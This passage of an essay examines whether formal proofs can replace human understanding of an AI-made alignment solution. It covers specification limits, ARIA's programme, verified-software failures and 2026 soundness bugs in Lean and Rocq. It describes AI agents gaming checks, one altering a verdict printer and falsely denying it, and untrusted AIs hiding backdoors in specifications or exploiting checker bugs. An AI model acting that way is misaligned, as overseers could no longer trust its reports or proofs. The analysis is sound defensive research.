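Some barriers remain even with few objectives. Nayebi also considers methods in which each message shifts beliefs only gradually and the agents first work towards shared starting beliefs. If their beliefs initially differ by an amount ν, the bound becomes M N² (Dν + log(1/ε)), where *D* is the number of states. If agents have limited computing power and learn about each other's beliefs by sampling, the number of samples they need to notice a rare dangerous state may grow exponentially with *D*. This is a point in favour of proofs, which do not depend on sampling.

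These are worst-case results, and real human values may have a structure that makes agreement easier. The model also takes the scoring functions as given, so its agents disagree because they hold different beliefs about the state of the world, not because they define the objectives differently. The bounds therefore measure how hard it is to agree on how well things are going, and they don't show whether human values have a short formal statement. They are a reason not to attempt a complete specification all at once if everyone it affects must also agree on how each part of it applies.

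### Specifying only what would be catastrophic

Supporters of formal specifications mostly accept this advice. David Dalrymple, first author of the guaranteed safe AI framework, proposes specifying the absence of catastrophe and a few limited tasks, such as supplying clean water. Dalrymple compares this to protecting people's hearing, which someone who knows nothing about music can do by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

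Dalrymple calls the underlying assumption the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. *Safety First* defines it precisely as the claim that there is a set of human-understandable features of possible futures such that keeping them all near zero makes humanity very likely to survive. The hypothesis also requires that technology within reach can keep them there. Dalrymple hoped for a specification that would keep people safe for a few weeks while they looked for something better, and the plan's explainers warn that relying on it for decades could be risky.

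This answers Nayebi's main bound, because the number of objectives is small. It also helps with unclear cases. A decibel limit does not have to identify exactly which sounds damage hearing, as long as it errs on the side of forbidding harmless ones. A specification could likewise forbid everything close to manipulation without settling where manipulation begins.

The reply still needs a quantity that, like sound pressure, people can define exactly and that reliably rises before the harm occurs. Such a quantity may exist for killing, but one is much harder to find for damage to people's minds, which Dalrymple's plan also has to cover. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple replaces the shutdown button with a timer, so that the AI stops periodically and people can change course. This works only if the specification keeps most people "physically and mentally intact". If the AI has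 manipulated the people who are supposed to correct it, they will not use the pause to do so. So even the short list has to cover something like the case of Alice and Bob.

Supporters must also show that the list is long enough. A checker can confirm that an AI keeps every listed feature near zero, but the proof doesn't show that humans will survive as a result. Dalrymple asks only that people be "reasonably confident" of this, which makes it a fuzzy judgement in Bowkis and colleagues' sense. An AI that searches hard for ways to achieve its task within the rules may also find one that causes a catastrophe nobody listed. Adding more prohibitions reduces this risk but may leave the AI unable to do anything useful. An AI that does nothing would satisfy many lists of prohibitions, just as the program that returned an empty list satisfied the first specification for sorting. One participant in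 the 2019 thread argued that a safe AI must at least be able to stop other people's dangerous AI projects, and doing that requires a great deal of freedom to act.

A short list may also leave out the property people most need from an AI-made alignment solution. Rules against killing or poisoning people restrict what an AI does to the world. If people intend to use the solution to train a more capable successor, they need to know that the successor will not scheme. Because that is a single property, shortening the list of human values does not make it easier to define, and Bowkis and colleagues say people can only infer it from proxies.

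## The case that understanding moves into the specification

Someone may accept that people can specify a good deal about an AI and still doubt that a proof frees them from understanding it. On this view, people who have a proof no longer need to follow the solution or the argument for it, but they must understand the specification and its assumptions well enough to rely on them. Computer scientists argued about this from 1979 to 1989, about programs that ran payrolls and missile warnings.

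### Proofs as messages

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that formal logic has little to do with why mathematicians believe theorems. A mathematician tells colleagues about a proof and writes it up if they find it interesting. Referees and readers look for mistakes, restate the result in their own terms, generalise it and use it elsewhere. A theorem becomes believable by surviving this slow process. Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for eleven years before Heawood found the flaw.

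De Millo and colleagues argued that formal proofs about programs can't go through this process because they are long and shallow and nobody wants to read them. In their view, people have to believe such proofs "blindly, as a pure act of faith", or not at all.

Another of their objections is that what people want from a program starts out informal, while the program is formal, so somebody has to take an informal step from one to the other. Specifications of algorithms are concise and general and may stay the same for centuries, but those of real systems are often as large as the systems themselves and change daily. The French national railway's payroll program, for example, had to handle more than 3,000 pay rates. Designers also revise the specification when the program fails, and revise the program to suit the specification, until neither is an independent check on the other. The same worry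 about independence applies when one AI drafts both the specification and the program.

The journal printed letters in reply from Pomerantz, Glazer and others (1979) as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*. The longest came from W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification. Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces either, because people trust the compiler. He agreed that no proof can show that a specification is what users wanted. He expected the bugs left in verified programs to resemble a union's work-to-rule, such as a program that sends out a check for $0.00 because its specification didn't forbid it.

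Joshua Turner, another correspondent, objected that a formal specification is itself a program, about as long and error-prone as the one under test. A verifier would then show only that two encodings agree. This is true of some specifications, but the specification of sorting has two short conditions, however long the program is. Richard Hill, who had spent ten years on statistical software, found that errors in specifications took much more work to fix than bugs, because they often forced a rewrite. He considered better ways to avoid them a more urgent need than better proofs.

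In his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to De Millo and colleagues that an election can't decide whether a theorem is correct. In a later comment on the letter, he credited them with excellent observations but complained that they had argued against a view of verification that only its most naive supporters held.

The supporters of verification have largely won the argument about unread proofs. De Millo and colleagues predicted that no verifier would ever report success on a real system, but engineers have since proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, is correct. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan for a UK research programme, reports that seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Relying on a checker is also not blind faith if sceptics can inspect or rewrite it.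 But the informal step remains, as Maurer conceded in 1979.

### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960 an early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a missile attack on the United States. Officers took 15 to 20 minutes to establish that the warning was false. The radar had apparently picked up echoes from the moon.

In *The Limits of Correctness*, written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) asked whether a proof that the warning system was correct would have stopped it from mistaking the moon for missiles. Designers form a model of the problem and then write a program in terms of that model. A proof can show that the program matches the model, but not that the model matches the world. If the designers had not thought of the moon, the program could have made this mistake while fully meeting its specification. Smith concluded that proofs of such systems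 should not reassure anyone.

Peter Ladkin, in a reply to Smith, calls this a drastic conclusion. It goes too far if it means that proofs are worthless, because a warning system can also fail through faulty code, which proofs address. How much proofs help depends on how often faulty code causes the failure. The blogger egdaylight quotes the safety researcher Nancy Leveson as saying that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". But those accidents mostly involved software whose makers wanted it to work. An AI trying to get around its restrictions might exploit coding faults that ordinary users never trigger, so proofs could be more useful against it than Leveson's observation suggests.

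### Programs as physical things

The philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he argued that supporters of verification confused algorithms with programs running on computers. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program causes physical events, and people can learn what it will do only from experience. Fetzer concluded that a completely reliable guarantee of its performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

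In the letter *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), Ardis, Basili and eight other researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said it attacked a claim their field did not make. Fetzer answered that the field's founders, including Tony Hoare, had made it. Hoare had called programming an exact science, but he also wrote that confidence in a proved system is limited by "the reliability of the electronics". *Can Programs Be Verified?* (2012), a bibliography of the debate, quotes the passage. Leveson, who also signed the letter, says in the column egdaylight quotes that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent, which is close to what Fetzer had argued.

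The logician Jon Barwise resolved much of the quarrel in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). He explained that a proof of correctness is about a mathematical model of a computer, and is useful to the extent that the model fits the machine. All applied mathematics works this way. If Fetzer's argument ruled out verifying programs, it would also rule out calculating whether a bridge will stand. Models of computers are better than most, because people designed the machines and know how they work.

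Barwise was much less confident about whole systems, which include users and surroundings. A model of a user may need to cover what she believes about the program, what she wants and how well she can handle a mouse. Barwise wrote that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison.

### Where trust concentrates now

The programme behind *Safeguarded AI*, run by the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a research funder, aims to let fleets of AI agents produce proved software and models. As this work grows, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA therefore also funds tools that help people question both, for example by showing them edge cases and hidden assumptions. The hope is that a small team can then direct and audit a much larger fleet of agents.

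One open question Ammann lists is how much AI can help people with this work if it is not reliable and aligned. A sound checker gives little protection if an untrusted AI also helps write the specification, because the AI can then put its own goals into the one text that people still have to judge.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) reach a similar view in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, a paper on testing AI models. They describe a "post-comprehension regime" in which people can no longer write questions hard enough to separate the best models, or check the answers. They say formal verification would help, but people would still have to understand how the tools behave and make sure the inputs are well specified.

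In their own method, AI models criticise each other's questions and answers, and people rule only on narrow disputes, such as whether a counterexample refutes a particular step. A critic may also object that the question itself is defective, perhaps because it has two incompatible readings. A proof checker can't detect this defect, because it receives only one formal reading. But an answer that survives criticism may still be wrong, while a sound checker rejects every invalid step. The two methods could be combined, with critics examining the specification and a proof checker verifying the proof.

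### Correct results that nobody grasps

In July 2026 someone used the AI model Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one polynomial map can undo another. A short calculation confirms that the counterexample works. The mathematician Terence Tao said it looked like a "massive miracle" and wrote an explanation of it.

Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, use this case to argue that a result can be "verified yet rootless", meaning that anyone can check it but nobody understands it well enough to teach it or build on it. They cite Tao's observation that people who get a proof by prompting an AI often can't answer questions about it, which leads to fewer seminars and collaborations. They regard a formally verified proof as the purest example of a checkable result that nobody yet understands. Their remedy involves a memory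 technology of their own, but a reader can accept the diagnosis without accepting the remedy.

The Jacobian case also shows that people can do without an explanation of why a construction works. Mathematicians knew what the conjecture meant before the AI refuted it, so they know exactly what the calculation establishes. They lack that explanation, which makes the construction harder to extend, but the refutation is still correct.

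The missing explanation could matter more for an alignment solution, because people will want to modify the system and use it in new conditions. If one of the proof's assumptions fails, the theorem no longer applies, and people who never knew why the solution worked can't tell whether it will keep working or how to repair it. They may also have left themselves without a fallback. De Millo and colleagues noted that the designers of Euclid, a programming language for verified programs, made no special provision for handling errors because verified programs were not supposed to have any.

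Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, accepts that nobody will ever fully understand complex software and asks people to manage the gaps. They should state what they understand, record what they are assuming, make someone responsible and keep the record current as the system changes. People could use such a record to see when to stop relying on a proof, but they would still need something else to rely on.

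### Three tests of whether people gain

People gained when they stopped reading machine code and read programs instead. They might gain nothing by replacing a payroll program with an equally long list of pay rules. To tell which case a proof resembles, we can compare what people still have to read with what the proof lets them stop reading. Moving the burden of understanding into the specification is a gain when the remaining text is:

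1. Shorter. The count has to include the statement, every definition it uses and the assumptions about the world. A one-line theorem that an AI does no harm is as long as its definition of harm.
2. More stable. People have to review a specification again whenever it changes, so the measure is how often and how much it changes as the system and its uses develop. The specification of sorting has outlasted many sorting programs, while a payroll specification changes with every pay agreement.
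3. Easier to judge. Researchers can give people specifications with known faults and count how many they find, then do the same with the code or argument that the specification would replace.

De Millo and colleagues anticipated the tests of length and stability when they contrasted algorithms with real systems. Ease of judgement matters most, because a short and stable specification is dangerous if people misread it. Experts misjudged even GPT-4's short specification for finding the shared elements of two lists.

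The result also depends on what the proposal is compared with. If no human can follow an AI's alignment solution, almost any specification is easier to judge than the solution itself, so the proposal passes too easily. It is fairer to compare the proposal with what people would otherwise do, such as using a less capable system that they understand or running more tests.

### Proving every layer together

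Supporters of verification have a reply that mainly addresses the length of specifications. Software depends on a compiler and a processor, and each needs a specification, which can be far longer than that of the program itself. *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope*, an essay by an engineer who builds verified systems, compares a book-length definition of a programming language with a one-page description of a small but important program. Every extra layer may therefore seem to give people more to read.

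The combined system can also be unsafe even when the proof for each layer is valid, because the proofs may rest on different assumptions. Suppose a program tries to read the 101st item in a list of 100. The programmer's proof may assume that this returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's proof treats it as an error after which anything may happen. The compiler could then delete a safety check that the program relies on.

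The essay's solution is to prove all the layers together in one proof system. Let *B* be the rules of the language that describes the circuits, *M* the rules for the processor's instructions, *L* the rules of the programming language and *A* the specification of the application. In simplified form, proofs about the processor, the compiler and the program establish

B ⇒ M, M ⇒ L and L ⇒ A, and therefore B ⇒ A.

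*M* and *L* no longer appear in the conclusion. The proof of B ⇒ M fails if *M* describes something the processor doesn't do, and the proof of M ⇒ L fails if *M* leaves out too much. If every proof succeeds, any mistake left in *M* or *L* makes no difference to *A*, so a sceptic need not read either. In the essay's words, "only the top and bottom specification layers remain trusted". In Appel and colleagues' proof-carrying code, a sceptic could skip the 1,465 lines describing the Sparc processor if someone also proved the chip's design correct.

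Engineers have done this for small systems. One project produced a single proof covering all the digital parts of an internet-connected lightbulb, from the program down to the processor design. Another covered the software of a garage-door opener, including the cryptography that lets only the owner operate it.

This gain in length applies only to the layers inside the machine. The essay accepts that the top-level specification will remain hard to get right. The garage-door system identifies the owner as whoever holds a certain secret key. If a thief copies the key, the door opens for the thief and the theorem is still true. Engineers can include more of the world in the proof, but they have to decide which parts. A proof that covered the sky over Greenland would have exposed the fault in the 1960 warning system only if someone had included the moon.

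## The case for proving software around the AI and not the AI itself

Proving properties of objects that people designed is easier than proving properties of the natural world. Some supporters of verification therefore want proofs about the programs, communication protocols and computer chips that AI systems write or depend on. They would leave the AI's values to other methods, such as training and testing. People can require that a program recover the file it compressed, or that a firewall pass on only messages from approved senders, without having to define harm or scheming.

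### Why ARIA changed its programme

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was originally more ambitious. In its thesis, David Dalrymple proposed implementing the guaranteed safe AI framework with a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI act only within an agreed specification. Other AI systems would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for the proofs, and train the AI doing the task into a network that is easier to prove things about. ARIA would have tested the idea on tasks such as balancing an electricity grid.

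Dalrymple also hoped that a successful demonstration would change the race to build AI. In a simple game-theory model, the competitors could rationally agree to use very capable AI only behind gatekeepers if this made unrestricted use safe within about 15 years and yielded more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's economic value in the meantime.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part shortly before funding applications closed. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded expectations. Many of the abilities ARIA had planned to fund now seemed likely to arrive anyway, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be chosen.

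Ammann, who has since succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives two reasons for the wider change. ARIA moved the £18 million it had reserved for machine learning into tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs because AI was progressing faster than expected. The programme also turned to making society more resilient because a timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. Neither reason is evidence that guarantees about an AI's effects are impossible.

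ARIA then dropped the next round of projects on physical systems such as power grids and made cybersecurity its main application. According to its programme page, the earlier plan assumed that dangerous AI might not become openly available, which proved wrong. A gatekeeper restrains only the AI of people who choose to use one, whereas secure software also resists attacks by everyone else's AI. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power, water and air-traffic systems, which now communicate over the internet instead of dedicated wires. In 2026 the £59 million programme invited some teams to build verified components and others to attack them.

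### A project in which nobody reviews the code

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) describes a strict division of labour between people and AI. A human decides what to build and checks whether each specification expresses that intention. AI agents, mostly Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, write the specifications, code and proofs. No human reviews the code or proofs.

The agents built programs that check the answers of automated solvers. Verus, a verifier for Rust, turns a program and its specification into formulas that would be true if the program broke the specification, then uses the solver z3 to look for values that make them true. If z3 finds such values, anyone can check them. If z3 returns "unsatisfiable", Verus accepts the program, but there is nothing to inspect. An AI that is rewarded for passing Verus therefore has a reason to look for bugs in z3.

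Philipp accepts an "unsatisfiable" answer only with a certificate that a verified program can check. Suppose a solver reports that no true-or-false values of *x* and *y* satisfy all four of these conditions:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x or y
4. not x or not y

The certificate needs two steps. Step 5 is the claim that *x* is true, with conditions 1 and 2 listed as the justification. If *x* were false, condition 1 would make *y* true, and condition 2 would fail. Step 6 is a contradiction, with 5, 3 and 4 listed as the justification. Since *x* is true, condition 3 makes *y* true, and condition 4 fails. Each step lists what to use and in which order, so the checker never has to search, which keeps it simple enough to prove correct.

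For most kinds of certificate, the agents wrote one checker in Isabelle and a faster one in Rust, which they verified with Verus. After a specification passes review, the agents writing the code may report that it is unworkable but must not change it. A separate agent repeats every test from a clean start, since an agent's evidence about its own work does not count. Every product comes with a list of what its users must still trust.

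The agents wrote 44,653 lines of Isabelle and 87,245 lines of Rust for the checkers. The specifications for human review came to 2,546 lines, plus 2,538 lines restating them for Verus, which together are about 4 percent as much text. This leaves people much less to read, and they also know far better what a correct checker should do than what an aligned AI should do.

Verus had used z3 to verify the Rust checkers, so the project still depended on trusting z3, which it was meant to make unnecessary. Philipp therefore ran the checkers on every answer z3 had given in verifying the three checkers and 17 example programs. They certified all 3,726 answers in about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus had taken. A checker that does not depend on Verus also accepted every answer, so the argument is not circular. But nine of the examples came from Philipp's own tutorial and an agent had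 written the other eight, so the result can't be used to estimate how well the method would work on other people's code.

The agents also produced convincing evidence for work that was wrong. They wrote a formal description of one stage of Verus's translation, and their own validation program reported complete success every time, but four of six independent reviews found faults in the description. One fault let a false proof through the whole process because two programs divided the same text into symbols differently.

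Philipp then planted defects to see what would stop them. The verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary software that enforced the project's rules had six gaps. It blocked agents from changing a frozen specification with their editing tools, but not with a common shell command. It also counted a test that compared a file with itself as a pass. One AI attacker altered the function that prints the verdict so that it could print "verified" for a rejected certificate, and the attacker then reported that it had created nothing. After Philipp fixed the gaps, the planted defects no longer got through, but the guards still run under the agents' user account, where a determined agent might disable them.

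A proof that software meets its specification cannot catch a backdoor that the specification permits. The specification for one checker requires only that every certificate it accepts be correct. A checker could meet that requirement and still secretly copy its input to an outside channel, or reject valid certificates whenever it saw a hidden signal. A person can prevent such backdoors only by noticing that the specification doesn't rule them out.

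### How verified software has failed

Before AI agents did verification work, software that people had verified also failed mostly outside the proved part. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs found by examining three such systems, which keep data consistent across several computers.

| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
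|---|---|---|
| Layer connecting the proved code to the network, disk and operating system | 11 | A user could hide a second command inside the text of the first |
| Specifications | 2 | A server could carry out the same request twice and still meet its specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | When the prover crashed, the build tool reported that the program had passed |
| Proved protocols | 0 | |

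The connecting layer and the other faulty parts were typically only a few hundred lines long. Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting layer crashed or hung servers in systems meant to keep working when a computer fails. One server ran out of memory while running a function generated from proved code, because the proof did not cover memory use.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching the verified systems, looked specifically for protocol bugs, and found none. Users and developers had reported 12 protocol bugs in four unverified systems in a single year. Those systems were larger and had many more users, so the totals are not directly comparable. Still, finding none after such a search is good evidence that the proofs worked for the parts of the systems they covered.

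The bug about repeated requests was a gap in the specification. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the server's protection against carrying out a request twice, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification did not cover this, and that they did not take the property they had proved to include it. Fonseca and colleagues counted it as a bug because applications generally expect such protection. A proof assistant could not settle this disagreement about what the system should guarantee.

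Wi-Fi security failed because of how its handshake and encryption worked together. In 2005 researchers published proof sketches for the WPA2 handshake, the four messages a device and a router exchange to agree on a secret key. Other proofs showed that the encryption was secure as long as it never reused a packet number with the same key. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to force this reuse.

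Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, explain the attack. When the device receives the third message, it installs the key, sets the packet number to zero and sends a confirmation. An attacker blocks the confirmation, so the router sends the third message again. The device reinstalls the same key and goes back to packet zero. The encryption hides a message *m* by combining it with a string of bits *s*, which depends only on the key and the packet number. If two messages share the same *s*, an eavesdropper can cancel it:

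(m₁ ⊕ s) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ s) = m₁ ⊕ m₂

Here ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Someone who knows or guesses one message can now read the other.

The key stayed secret throughout, consistent with the handshake proof. But the proof for the encryption relied on a condition that the handshake could break, and *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, concludes that apparently nobody had looked closely at how the two parts worked together. The first repairs also failed. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model detailed enough to show the attacks, and proved that certain later repairs stop them. The model had to include a power-saving sleep mode that seemed irrelevant to security.

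In the case of lean-zip, a compression library that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, the serious fault lay underneath the proved program. One of its main theorems covers all data under a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 experiment in which an AI agent attacked a copy of a verified program. The proofs and documentation had been removed so that the agent would not know the program was verified. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it did find one in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program.

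To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves *n* + 24. On a 64-bit computer this sum starts again from zero at 2^64, so a file that claims to contain 2^64 − 1 bytes leads to

(2^64 − 1) + 24 = 23 (mod 2^64)

The runtime reserves about 23 bytes, the program copies in far more, and the excess overwrites whatever is next in memory. A 156-byte ZIP file is enough to cause this. The proof assumed that the runtime worked, much as the proofs in proof-carrying code assumed that the processor matched its description.

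The agent also crashed lean-zip with a file that had an enormous size declared in its header. The code that reads these headers had no proofs, and the theorem above would not have helped, because it covers only data that lean-zip has compressed. The theorem also doesn't require compression to make files smaller. A pair of programs that left every file unchanged would satisfy it, which is one reason to want the library's other proofs about the compression format.

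Philipp found another kind of gap in Sundance, a solver that produces proofs. If a user stated that *x* is 1, withdrew the statement, and then stated that *x* is 2, Sundance ignored the withdrawal and proved that *x* cannot be both. A verified checker accepted the proof because it was correct, even though it was for a different problem from the one the user had posed. The remedy is for the checker to read the original problem directly.

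### What this offers someone choosing an alignment solution

Suppose people are considering an AI-made training method that none of them understands. If we count only catastrophes that a misaligned AI causes, the risk is

P(catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

Proofs about the surrounding software can reduce the second factor. They could show that the AI's only connection to the internet passes through a firewall with known rules, or that the AI cannot alter the records of what it does. They could also show that the training program carries out the method as written, which would rule out some mistakes but would not establish that the method works. The record of failures suggests that the proved parts would hold up well and that testing should focus on the connections between parts, the layers underneath and the specifications.

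The first factor still depends on other evidence. A firewall passes on both honest reports and persuasive lies if they come from an approved sender. How much this matters depends on the AI's job. If the AI writes a compression library, people can accept only code that comes with a proof, and check the proof. If it gives strategic advice or designs its successor, it can do harm through the outputs people wanted from it, and no proof about the network connection will prevent that.

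Producing the verified software also requires some trust in AI. Philipp designed the project to withstand agents that cheat to pass a test, but not agents with targeted malicious aims. A malicious agent would do best to leave a backdoor in the specification, because agents draft it and only a reviewer can find a backdoor there.

Proving the software around an AI makes sense whichever alignment solution people choose, since secure software is useful even if nobody ever defines alignment. With these proofs alone, people could reasonably give an AI they do not understand a job whose results a checker can judge completely, but they would have no more reason than before to let it train its successor.

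## Whether a proof checker can be trusted when an AI writes the proof

The argument for relying on an alignment solution that nobody understands depends on the checker rejecting every invalid proof. Designers keep a checker's kernel small so that people can verify this. But in 2026, people working with AI models found soundness bugs in Rocq and Lean, and one false proof got past two Lean checkers.

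### Honest mistakes and deliberate attacks

Suppose a bug makes the kernel accept one invalid proof in a trillion. A mathematician who makes mistakes at random will almost never hit the bug, so the kernel may be used for decades without accepting a false theorem. But a prover that is trying to get a false theorem accepted will search for such a proof, so the bug's rarity in ordinary use gives little protection.

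An AI can learn to exploit bugs in a proof checker without planning to deceive anyone. Companies can train a model to write proofs by rewarding it whenever Lean accepts one. If one attempt in 100,000 exploits a bug, a million attempts earn about ten rewards for cheating, and training makes the model more likely to cheat again. The blog post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* warns that a model trained until it defeats both Lean's kernel and the company's monitoring "is probably a model that can fool many humans".

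An attacker can also target parts of Lean outside the kernel, because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it. Mathematicians use these programs to add notation and automate proofs, but a hostile file can use them to alter the user's copy of Lean or to redefine the command "theorem", so that the text on the screen no longer matches what Lean is proving. The Lean Language Reference therefore describes a series of increasingly strict checks and reserves the strictest for high-risk cases, including prize competitions and "unaligned AI".

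### The soundness bugs of 2026

People working with Anthropic's model Claude found seven soundness bugs in Rocq, which had been in use for more than thirty years. In July, people began making similar discoveries in Lean. Patrick Hulin, working with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a bug that let a hostile program make the kernel accept any theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) explains that the program had to run in the same process as the kernel, where more direct attacks were already possible.

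On 25 July, three days after the fix, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof even though it was false.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, explains what went wrong. While processing a complicated kind of definition, the kernel discarded one part without checking it. A meaningless expression there could lead the kernel to accept a proof of "false", from which every statement follows. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of "false" on 28 July, and Lean's developers had a fix an hour later.

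The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. That version did check the expression that the official kernel had skipped, but wrongly accepted it because of an unrelated bug. The bug had been public for about a week, and nanoda's developers had already fixed it. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI had seen the bug report. If it had, publishing the report gave an attacker one of the two bugs it needed to fool anyone who had not updated nanoda.

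Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI specialised in cybersecurity to find six more programming mistakes in the official kernel. Nanoda caught all six. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) classes three of them as definite soundness bugs. Selsam's next reports, in August, contained three more ways to prove "false", which the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describes:

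| What went wrong | Which checkers avoided the error |
|---|---|
| The kernel reused earlier answers in a way that made its verdict depend on the order of its questions | Nanoda rejected both of the exploits that an OpenAI agent built |
| When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proposition, it assumed that it was not, and skipped a safeguard | Nanoda made the same mistake; Lean4Lean probably did not |
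| A counter in Lean's runtime overflowed and corrupted the kernel's memory | Kernels that do not use Lean's runtime |

The memory error could occur only on a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory. Lean's developers also stopped supporting old versions of a widely used arithmetic library, because bugs in them could produce unsound results in rare cases.

All three August exploits needed specially constructed input. Ordinary Lean source code would not have triggered them, so they give mathematicians little reason to doubt theorems that people proved in good faith. De Moura also describes the Collatz bug as a mistake in the program, not in Lean's logic. But a deliberate search exposed these bugs, and an untrusted AI could search for others to exploit.

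### Keeping the prover away from the checker

Lean's developers recommend using their tool comparator to check any proof that may be malicious. Reservoir's *Comparator* explains how the tool keeps hostile code away from the kernel. The user has to write the theorem in a separate file before compiling anything from the AI, because a hostile file might alter the theorem when compiled.

Comparator builds the AI's file inside a sandbox, which limits what a program can do to the rest of the computer. It then exports the definitions and the proof as plain data, and the kernel checks them outside the sandbox. The data contains no program to run, so an attacker can only try to exploit how the kernel reads it. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* calls the exported file a "narrow, inert channel". This defence stops attacks like the one Hulin found, but it did not stop the Collatz disproof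 because the bad expression was in the exported data, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledged.

Reservoir's *SafeVerify* describes another comparison tool, which the PutnamBench mathematics benchmark has used to verify some solutions on its leaderboard. The tool reads the compiled files that Lean produces. Comparator's designers avoid loading these files because the computer copies them straight into memory, where a carefully malformed file could do damage.

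To confirm that the AI has proved the requested theorem, comparator checks that the theorem's wording and every definition it depends on match the request. If it checked only the wording, an AI could redefine "safe" to mean "equal to itself" and then prove that its system is safe.

This protection is weaker when the user leaves a blank for the AI to fill. Suppose someone wants to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and asks for a proof of

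RiemannHypothesis ↔ Answer

with "Answer" left blank. They expect "true" or "false". An AI can define "Answer" as the Riemann hypothesis and prove in one line that the hypothesis is equivalent to itself. Comparator's documentation says that an additional verifier, possibly a person, must always examine how the AI has filled such blanks.

An AI-made alignment solution would also fill a blank, because people would be asking for some system that meets their specification. If the specification is strong enough, it does not matter which system the AI chooses, just as any number will do when someone asks for a number greater than 37. If the specification is weak, the AI can submit a system that meets it without doing what people wanted, like the sorting program that always returned an empty list.

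### An extra axiom and a short proof of Fermat's last theorem

In September 2026, the security company Trail of Bits published a screenshot in which Lean 4.33.1 appeared to accept a very short proof of Fermat's last theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains the trick, which the company found while testing GPT-5.6 as a code reviewer. The kernel was working correctly, but there was a fault in native evaluation, a faster way of doing calculations.

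Normally the kernel carries out any calculation in a proof itself, following the rules of the logic. This can be slow. With native evaluation, Lean compiles the calculation, runs it as an ordinary program, and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. The kernel accepts the axiom without repeating the calculation.

The compiled program for one function, which cuts out part of a text, did not match the function's logical definition. Given an extreme position in the text, the definition returned an empty text, while the program returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals one that is not empty. Any statement follows from that contradiction, including Fermat's last theorem.

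Lean displayed its usual check marks, but anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen a fourth besides Lean's three standard ones. Its name showed that it came from native evaluation. Comparator would have rejected the proof if the user had permitted only the standard three.

That fourth axiom greatly enlarges the trusted base. People who accept it have to trust Lean's compiler and trust that, wherever a library supplies a fast version of a function, it agrees with the logical definition on every input. In this case, the developers merged a fix for the memory error within about three hours, but the fast version and the logical definition still disagreed until five days after the report.

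Refusing all such axioms means rejecting proofs from some legitimate tools that use native evaluation, such as bv_decide, which proves facts about fixed-length binary numbers. Since version 4.29, Lean has recorded a separate axiom for each native calculation, so a sceptic can at least see which results to recompute. Independent kernels can't check these calculations because they don't have Lean's compiler.

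### Why two checkers help less than they seem to

A second kernel, written by different people in a different language, is unlikely to repeat an ordinary coding mistake. This is why nanoda caught most of the bugs in the official kernel. Lean runs a public Kernel Arena where anyone can submit a checker. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries, in languages including Rust, Haskell and COBOL, though some were variants of others. The Arena tested them on 97 invalid proofs.

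Twenty-seven entries accepted none of the invalid proofs, although some declined to process a few. The other nine accepted between one and six each, and six of them accepted the same one. That proof involved nested definitions, the same difficult area in which the official kernel had failed on the Collatz disproof. Different programmers seem to make mistakes in the same places. The Arena also can test only for kinds of error that somebody has already thought of.

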